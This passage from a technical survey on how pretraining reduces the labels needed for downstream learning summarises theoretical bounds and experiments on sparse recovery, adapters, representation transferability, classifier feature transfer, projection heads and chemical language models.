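| The same 18 with 5 wrong signs, plus 30 irrelevant coordinates | 114 | 373 | 88 |

A clean start cuts the noiseless requirement about fivefold and roughly matches the weighted Lasso. Fine-tuning does worse in the third row because it has to relearn the signs that were wrong and its penalty does not remove inherited mistakes. The weighted Lasso does not use signs and still puts some penalty on the inherited coordinates.

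With noisy labels, training also has to stop at the right time. The gradient of each new coordinate accumulates during training, and the coordinate enters the predictor when the total reaches 1 in suitable units. For a coordinate with the wrong sign, the total has to change by 2. If the relevant coordinates are strong enough compared with the noise, the theorem guarantees that they all enter before any new irrelevant one. The learner can then stop when the next new coordinate has a gradient too small to distinguish from noise.

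These are upper bounds, so the table doesn't prove that a learner without pretraining needs 204 labels. Without noise, a learner that could test all $4\times10^{61}$ sets of twenty coordinates could identify the target from 21 labels. With noise, even that learner needs more. If the noise's standard deviation equals the size of each coefficient, one label carries at most about 1.5 nats of information, while choosing twenty coordinates out of 10,000 takes about 142 nats. Any learner without pretraining then needs at least about 93 labels. The bound of 42 has an unspecified constant, so it isn't directly comparable with 93.

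### How strongly pretraining should change the features

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* presents an infinite-width theory in which a parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning. At $\gamma=0$, pretraining leaves the features unchanged. The exactly solvable case is a two-layer linear network with noiseless linear source and target tasks. After pretraining, the learner freezes the features and fits a head.

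With unlimited source data, pretraining stretches the representation along the source task's direction by an amount that depends on $\chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1$. Let $a$ now be the squared cosine between the source and target directions. For $n<d$, the test loss is

$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\left[1-a+\frac{a}{(1+\chi n/d)^2}\right],$$

compared with $1-n/d$ for a linear predictor without pretraining. Stronger feature learning always helps here unless the two directions are perpendicular. With $d=1{,}000$, $n=200$ and $a=0.64$, the loss is 0.80 without pretraining, 0.72 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.35 at $\gamma=10$.

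Limited source data also stretch the representation along a random noise direction and along a mixture of signal and noise. When source and target are the same task, the paper's formula gives a higher loss than no pretraining only if the square of the mixture's strength exceeds the product of the signal and noise strengths. Because the paper does not solve for these strengths, it shows that pretraining can hurt but not when training leads to this outcome.

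As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the features collapse to a single direction. If the target has no overlap with the noise, the loss after pretraining on $N\le d$ source examples is $1-aN/d$, and more downstream labels don't reduce it. Training without pretraining then does better once the number of downstream labels $n$ exceeds $aN$. With $a=0.64$, that threshold is 640 labels after pretraining on 1,000 source examples and 320 after pretraining on 500.

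In nonlinear networks, pretraining on a linear task lowered the loss on a quadratic task, but pretraining on a degree-five polynomial didn't help. The paper also used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, treating the class labels as numbers to predict with squared loss. There, the advantage of stronger feature learning during pretraining shrank as the number of target images grew.

### A simpler correction for a better model

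Most bounds in this field have the form $N^{-p}+n^{-q}$, with fixed exponents $p$ and $q$. More pretraining data shrink the first term but don't change how fast the second falls as downstream labels are added. Fukuchi and colleagues want pretraining to improve the exponent $q$. They split the pretrained model into an encoder and a head, freeze both, and train a small *adapter* between them. They call this *caulking* because the adapter fills the gap between the two parts.

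The assumption is that some adapter from a known class makes the combined model almost exactly right. The class has complexity index $\beta$ if about $J$ parameters can approximate any of its members to within order $J^{-\beta}$, so a higher $\beta$ means a simpler correction. Let $\alpha\le1$ measure how smoothly the frozen head responds to changes in its input, with 1 the smoothest. An adapter with $J$ parameters has an expected squared error of order

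$$J^{-2\alpha\beta}+\frac Jn .$$

The first term is the approximation error, and the second comes from fitting $J$ parameters to $n$ labels. The best $J$ balances them and gives a rate of $n^{-2\alpha\beta/(2\alpha\beta+1)}$, up to logarithms. At $\alpha=1$, raising $\beta$ from ½ to 2 changes the rate from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-4/5}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.01 then takes about 316 labels instead of 10,000. If the necessary adapter becomes simpler as $N$ grows, the exponent of $n$ improves with $N$.

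To compare this with training from scratch, Fukuchi and colleagues consider targets built by composing several functions. If the hardest component is twice differentiable and depends on ten variables, the best possible worst-case rate for learning it alone is $n^{-2/7}$, so an error of 0.01 requires about 10 million labels. If the pretrained model already contains that component and the adapter has to learn only a twice-differentiable function of one variable, the rate is again $n^{-4/5}$. The saving is large because the theorem assumes that pretraining has already learned the hardest component, and it gives no algorithm for learning it.

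In the experiments, a ResNet-50 needed a deeper adapter than a wider network with 68 million parameters, which did best with a single-layer adapter. This is consistent with the idea that better models need simpler corrections, but the comparison varies model size, not the amount of pretraining data.

### Choosing the encoder that needs the simplest head

*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* supplies a pretraining procedure for a related setting, with $T$ source tasks and $N/T$ labels for each. For every candidate encoder and every source task, it estimates how complex a head the task needs:

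1. Fit heads of every size $J$.
2. Choose the smallest size beyond which larger heads change the predictions by no more than sampling error would explain (Lepski's method).

The procedure then selects the encoder whose worst task needs the smallest head. It uses the same rule to choose the size of the downstream head. Under the paper's assumptions, the downstream excess risk is of order

$$\Big(\frac{n}{\log n}\Big)^{-\beta^*+O\left(1/\log^{\gamma}(N/T)\right)},$$

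where $\beta^*$ is the best power that any encoder in the class can achieve on all the tasks, and $\gamma$ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

The power approaches $\beta^*$ very slowly because the correction depends on a logarithm. Even at $\gamma=1$, halving the gap requires squaring the number of labels per task, for example from a million to a trillion. The source tasks must also represent the downstream tasks well, and their number must grow as a power of $\log(N/T)$. The result is conditional because no one has yet exhibited a class of encoders that satisfies the paper's complexity assumptions.

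As a simpler substitute for this procedure, the experiments add a penalty on the spectral norms of the weights, which limit how far each layer can stretch its input. The penalty lowered the error of four meta-learning methods on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on a different set of images.

### From squared error to wrong labels

Caulking is the only framework here with a proven classification rate. For two classes, the learner estimates the probability of class 1 and predicts that class when the estimate exceeds one half. The excess error rate is at most twice the square root of the mean squared error in the probabilities, so the bound becomes $n^{-\alpha\beta/(2\alpha\beta+1)}$, with half the previous exponent. At $\alpha=1$, raising $\beta$ from ½ to 2 reduces the labels needed for an excess error of 0.01 from 100 million to 100,000, again ignoring constants.

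The general conversion from mean squared error to excess classification error is loose when most inputs clearly belong to one class. If every true probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, a wrong prediction requires an estimation error of at least 0.4, so the excess error rate is at most the mean squared error divided by 0.16. A mean squared error of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error below 0.063, compared with 0.2 from the general rule. The bound on excess error also shrinks with the same power of $n$ as the mean squared error in regression.

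The exact results for PCA and diagonal networks are harder to extend to classification. They assume a linear target, but a class probability must stay between 0 and 1. Like the single-index theorems, these results also don't allow for label noise that depends on the input. When a linear predictor can separate the training classes, no finite weights minimise the cross-entropy loss, so the weights keep growing and their pretrained starting values may matter less the longer training continues.

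## What happens when the downstream classes or data differ

A hospital may use a network pretrained on photographs of animals and furniture to read medical scans, so both the inputs and the classes are new. Most of the guarantees so far don't cover this case, because they assume either that the input distribution stays the same (Ge and colleagues) or that the pretrained encoder can express the downstream target exactly (Tinati and Tu).

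### A bound that allows for mismatch

Deng and colleagues make neither assumption. They pretrain an encoder on one task, such as filling in missing parts of images, then freeze it and fit a new head for another task. To connect the two tasks, they define *representation transferability*. Let $h^*$ be the ideal encoder for the pretraining task, and give every encoder the best possible head. The tasks are transferable with constant $C$ and exponent $\beta$ if, for the pretrained encoder $h$,

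$$\text{downstream loss}(h)-\text{downstream loss}(h^*)\;\le\;C\,\big(\text{pretraining loss}(h)-\text{pretraining loss}(h^*)\big)^{\beta}.$$

They prove this with $\beta=\tfrac12$ for two kinds of image reconstruction followed by a task with two classes, assuming that some encoder can reconstruct the images perfectly. With this exponent, cutting the excess pretraining loss a hundredfold cuts its effect on the downstream bound only tenfold. The full bound is roughly

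$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;C\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^{\,\beta}+\frac{\text{head complexity}}{\sqrt n}+4L\,d_{\text{TV}}+\Delta_* .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the excess pretraining loss, $L$ is the largest possible downstream loss, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the pretraining and downstream input distributions. The last term, $\Delta_*$, is the excess risk that remains even with the encoder $h^*$ and its best head.

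At $L=1$, a distance of 0.1 makes the shift term add 0.4 to the bound, and a distance of 0.25 makes the bound uninformative. In masked pretraining, the distance is close to 1, because the encoder trains on images with missing patches while the downstream task uses whole images, and checking for missing patches tells the two apart almost perfectly. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for masked pretraining, although this is one of its two main applications.

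$\Delta_*$ is the approximation error of a frozen encoder, and more pretraining or downstream data can't remove it. Deng and colleagues call it negligible when the tasks are well aligned, but they don't bound it.

The head-complexity term is easier to control because it depends on how well heads on the encoder can fit random labels, which can be estimated from unlabelled downstream inputs alone. Deng and colleagues added this term as a penalty during pretraining on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained on 4,096 labelled images from STL, another collection of small photographs. The penalty raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.5% with fine-tuning and from 55.3% to 56.8% with linear probing. With a penalty ten times as strong, linear probing reached only 26.8%.

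### What a classifier learns in one gradient step

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026; first appeared at NeurIPS 2025) works out how a classifier represents classes it never trained on. The encoder is a layer of $r$ neurons with random starting weights and a ReLU activation shifted to have mean zero. Each pair of the $K$ training classes has its own random head for telling the two classes apart. The encoder takes one gradient step on the squared error, with $N$, $d$ and $r$ all growing in proportion.

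The *spike direction* of classes $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the inputs in class $i$ minus the sum of those in class $j$, divided by $N$. With equally large classes this is

$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{\text{mean}_i-\text{mean}_j}{K}.$$

Yoo and colleagues prove that the gradient is almost entirely made up of these directions. With a learning rate of 1, the response of neuron $k$ to a new input $x$ changes approximately from $\sigma(w_k\cdot x)$ to

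$$\sigma\Big(w_k\cdot x+\tfrac12\sum_{i<j}a_{ij,k}\,\beta_{ij}\cdot x\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation and $a_{ij,k}$ is the neuron's random weight in the head for classes $i$ and $j$.

Training therefore affects a new input only through its inner products with the spike directions. If the input is perpendicular to all of them, the encoder treats it much as it did before training. Training also doesn't help the encoder distinguish two inputs that have the same inner products, even if those are large. Since every spike direction is a difference of two class means, the directions span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Unseen classes have to differ within that space for training to help separate them, a requirement similar to task diversity.

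### Opposite sides and the same side

Suppose the network has learned to tell dogs from cats, so that $\beta$ points from the average cat towards the average dog. The *train-unseen similarity* of an unseen class with average input $\mu$ is $\beta\cdot\mu$. Foxes might have a positive value, which puts them on the dog side, and lynxes a negative one.

The *cohesion* of a class is the average inner product between the representations of two of its members. The *separability* of two classes is minus the average inner product between a member of one and a member of the other. Both averages also run over the random starting weights. Yoo and colleagues express the two quantities as polynomials in the similarities. In a wide network with moderate similarities, the largest terms that come from training are

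$$\text{cohesion}\approx\frac{(\beta\cdot\mu)^2}{16},\qquad \text{separability}\approx-\frac{(\beta\cdot\mu_a)(\beta\cdot\mu_b)}{16}.$$

These terms give:

| Similarities of the two unseen classes | Cohesion | Separability | Squared distance between class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 and −8 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 and 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 and 4 | 4 and 1 | −2 | 1 |

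Stronger alignment raises both cohesion and separability for foxes and lynxes, which are on opposite sides. Foxes and wolves are both on the dog side, so stronger alignment raises their cohesion but lowers their separability. The distance between their class averages still grows, but the angle between them shrinks because both averages turn towards the same learned direction. A classifier that compares angles will therefore confuse the two classes more often.

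Cohesion equals the squared length of the class's average representation, so despite its name, it can rise because the whole class moves away from the origin, without its members moving closer together.

Yoo and colleagues found the same patterns when they evaluated the full polynomials numerically, but they did not prove that the patterns hold in general. They also treat the learned part of the representation as dominant, although their theorem shows only that it is at least of the same order as the random part.

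The analysis doesn't work out how many downstream labels are needed, but a simple example shows how alignment could reduce the number. Suppose the two unseen classes are again Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\mu$ of length 2 and noise of standard deviation 1. In 1,000 dimensions, a learner without pretraining needs around 500 labels to reach about 95% accuracy. A head that uses only the learned direction can reach 97.7% if $\mu$ lies along that direction, and it needs only a few labels to determine which class is on which side. If $\mu$ is at 60 degrees to the learned direction, the head can reach only 84.1%, however many labels it gets, and at a right angle it does no better than chance.

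### Related and unrelated training classes

In simulations with $N=d=r=2{,}048$, Yoo and colleagues confirmed both cases. When alignment increased on opposite sides, cohesion, separability and nearest-neighbour accuracy all rose. When it increased on the same side, cohesion rose but separability and nearest-neighbour accuracy tended to fall. These patterns mostly held with more training steps or layers, but in deeper networks separability sometimes fell at high similarity.

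They then used four image collections: CAR (car models), CUB (bird species), SOP (products sold online) and ISC (clothing). The test classes never appear in training. The score, *recall@1*, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in the representation belongs to the same class. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on one collection at a time scored:

| Training classes | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
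|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 car classes | 27.0% | 8.9% | 27.6% | 19.8% |
| 100 bird classes | 14.1% | 12.5% | 29.9% | 18.7% |
| 11,316 product classes | 17.5% | 9.8% | 36.6% | 30.8% |
| 3,985 clothing classes | 14.2% | 8.3% | 31.4% | 47.9% |

In 29 of 32 comparisons, networks scored highest on a test set after training on the matching collection. The comparisons included ResNet-50, networks pretrained on ImageNet, and extra training classes. In one exception, a ResNet-50 starting from random weights scored 6.6% on birds after training on birds and 9.8% after training on products.

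The next experiment added ImageNet classes to the matching collection. The related classes were 40 kinds of vehicle for CAR, 59 birds for CUB, and chosen sets of products and clothing for the other two. "All" means all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network and added classes | Cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random start, none | 27.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 47.9% |
| Related | 44.9% | 13.9% | 36.8% | 47.8% |
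| All | 31.6% | 14.1% | 36.6% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, random start, none | 21.0% | 6.6% | 37.5% | 47.4% |
| Related | 31.7% | 6.6% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| All | 32.9% | 9.7% | 37.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet start, none | 89.5% | 60.4% | 49.0% | 71.7% |
| Related | 89.1% | 60.1% | 48.8% | 70.5% |
| All | 76.0% | 53.7% | 47.4% | 68.3% |

Adding 40 vehicle classes raised the first network's score on cars by 18 points, but adding the other 960 classes removed most of that gain. In the ResNet-18 initialized with ImageNet weights, adding all classes lowered all four scores, by as much as 13.5 points on cars. This is *negative transfer*, in which extra training data make the result worse. But adding all classes gave the randomly initialized ResNet-50 its best scores on three of the four test sets, although its clothing score varied widely between runs.

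In the one-step theory, spike directions perpendicular to the new inputs should have hardly any effect, so the theory predicts neither the losses nor the gains from unrelated classes. The losses may occur because a network of fixed size has less capacity for cars when it also has to learn 960 other classes over many steps. The gains may occur because unrelated photographs can still teach a poorly trained network about edges and shapes.

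Yoo and colleagues also tested the prediction about unseen classes on the same side. They removed test classes until no two remaining classes were most often classified as the same training class. Recall@1 was on average 2.31 points higher than after removing the same number of classes at random. The difference ranged from −6.04 to 12.71 points and was positive in 53 of 64 cases.

### Repairing the pretraining task with labels

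Teng, Huang and He (2021), in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?*, prove that using some downstream labels to correct a pretraining task that teaches the wrong features can fail. They start from the reconstruction task of Lee and colleagues, which saves the most labels when the hidden part $x_2$ of the input and the visible part $x_1$ are independent given the class. When the two parts aren't, Teng and colleagues try to learn a filter $f$ that removes the remaining dependence, and then pretrain on $f(x_1)$ instead of $x_1$.

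The filter should keep everything that helps to predict the class, but given the class it should be uncorrelated with $x_2$. Teng and colleagues therefore minimise

$$\text{error in predicting the class from }f(x_1)\;-\;\lambda\cdot\text{error in predicting }x_2\text{ from }f(x_1),$$

with a linear predictor in both terms. With unlimited data and a suitable $\lambda$, this finds a good filter for some distributions. But suppose $f$ outputs 500 numbers and only 200 labels are available. A linear predictor with 500 weights can fit any 200 labels exactly, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the class. A useless filter then makes the first error zero on the training data, and it makes the second error as large as possible.

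Teng and colleagues prove that if the number of labels is of smaller order than the number of outputs, there are distributions on which every minimiser fails, even with unlimited pretraining data. Downstream labels can't restore the lost information. Another bound depends on the filter's capacity, the number of arbitrary labels it can fit. For a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons, this capacity is at least 2,500.

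This lower bound holds on particular distributions, for filters that minimise this kind of loss. It doesn't rule out other uses of the labels, such as fine-tuning or choosing between trained encoders.

On CIFAR-10, when the pretraining task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, standard pretraining gave 74.3% accuracy. With filters trained on 1,000 to 15,000 labels, accuracy was between 42.5% and 44.8%. Doubling the network's size raised the standard result to 77.9% but lowered the result with filters from 44.5% to 38.7%, in line with the capacity bound. A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because fifteen times as many labels raised accuracy by only two points.

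### What the discarded projection head protects

A simpler protection against mismatch, used in SimCLR, is to discard the projection head after pretraining. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, explain why this helps, starting with a linear encoder $W_1$ and a linear projection head $W_2$. If $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$ at the start of training, gradient descent with very small steps preserves this balance. The singular values of the whole network $W_2W_1$ are then the squares of the encoder's, so features differ more in relative strength after the head than before it.

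In their data model, each feature is $\phi$ or $-\phi$. Augmentation replaces its sign with a random one with probability $\alpha$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the network has room for the feature, its weight after pretraining is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}{\phi^2+\sigma^2}\ \text{after the head},\qquad\sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}{\phi^2+\sigma^2}}\ \text{before it}.$$

In an example with ten features of strength 1 and no added noise, augmentation leaves nine intact but disrupts the one that determines the downstream class, with $\alpha=0.84$. That feature has weight 0.4 before the head and 0.16 after it, while the others have weight 1. A standard bound on the number of labels a large-margin linear classifier needs grows with the squared length of the representation divided by the squared margin. This ratio is 57 before the head and 353 after it.

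Removing the head also helps if the class feature was very weak or very strong during pretraining. At $\alpha=0$ and $\sigma=1$, features of strength 0.1 and 10 both get about a fifth of the weight of a feature of strength 1 with the head, and almost half without it. If the class feature already has the largest weight, removing the head reduces its weight relative to the other features.

The comparison is between upper bounds and depends on how the learner fits the downstream classifier. In the ten-feature example, ordinary least squares with enough labels would undo the rescaling and make the same predictions from either representation.

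Nonlinear layers can preserve a feature more completely. Xue and colleagues consider augmentation that always randomises a feature's sign, so that the contrastive loss pushes the feature's output to zero. With ReLU-like activations and suitable starting weights, the output can reach exactly zero because the feature falls below a threshold in the head. The feature's gradient then vanishes, so the encoder keeps a nonzero weight on it. Strong weight decay removes this benefit by shrinking the unused weight.

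The same argument shows how an encoder can keep subclass features that class collapse removes from the final output. After supervised contrastive pretraining on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, a linear classifier for the 100 original classes reached 36.0% accuracy on features taken before the head and 25.7% on features taken after it. For the superclasses, the figures were 55.2% and 53.6%, so using features from before the head helped much more on the task that pretraining hadn't targeted.

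One experiment tested whether unequal weighting explains the benefit by replacing the trainable head with a fixed one that divides successive outputs by growing powers of a constant. When the downstream task was to recognise handwritten digits added to CIFAR images, both heads gave 97.3% accuracy, compared with 77.0% without a head. On the 100 CIFAR classes, accuracy was 30.2% with the fixed head, 36.0% with the trainable one and 21.8% without a head, so fixed reweighting accounted for a little over half of the gain.

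### Lower pretraining loss, worse probes

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) suggests that a mismatch between pretraining and downstream tasks matters even when the inputs are similar. Sagawa and Kojima trained networks with between 60,000 and 204 million parameters to predict masked symbols in molecules written as text strings. The largest training set had 42.4 billion symbols. They tested transfer on 36 tasks, such as classifying molecules by their activity against HIV and predicting quantum-chemical quantities.

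The pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters, data or computation, and larger models usually also did better downstream. But when Sagawa and Kojima followed one model with 4.9 million parameters through four passes over the data, fine-tuned performance soon levelled off and linear probing tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower pretraining loss was associated with worse linear probing. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass. This decline is relative to earlier checkpoints and doesn't mean that pretraining was worse than no pretraining, although they describe some of their results as negative transfer.

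The bound of Deng and colleagues offers a possible explanation that Sagawa and Kojima did not test. Pretraining and the downstream tasks may not share an ideal encoder, as they would need to for $\Delta_*$ to be negligible. This is more plausible than a shift in the inputs, because the masked-symbol loss also fell on the downstream molecules. To predict masked symbols, the encoder may learn how chemists write molecules as text, much of which has little to do with the molecules' properties. Longer pretraining would then bring the encoder closer to $h^*$, but $h^*$ itself would be poor for these tasks. Fine-tuning would suffer less because it can move the encoder away from $h^*$. Another possible cause is that representations from later in pretraining need more labels to fit a good linear head.

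Two other measures, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on gradients, didn't predict downstream performance reliably either. Sagawa and Kojima suggest testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task. For classification, about 1,300 held-out labels are enough to estimate the error rates of 17 checkpoints with trained heads, all to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability. This number doesn't depend on the encoder's size, because the labels are used only to choose between finished models.
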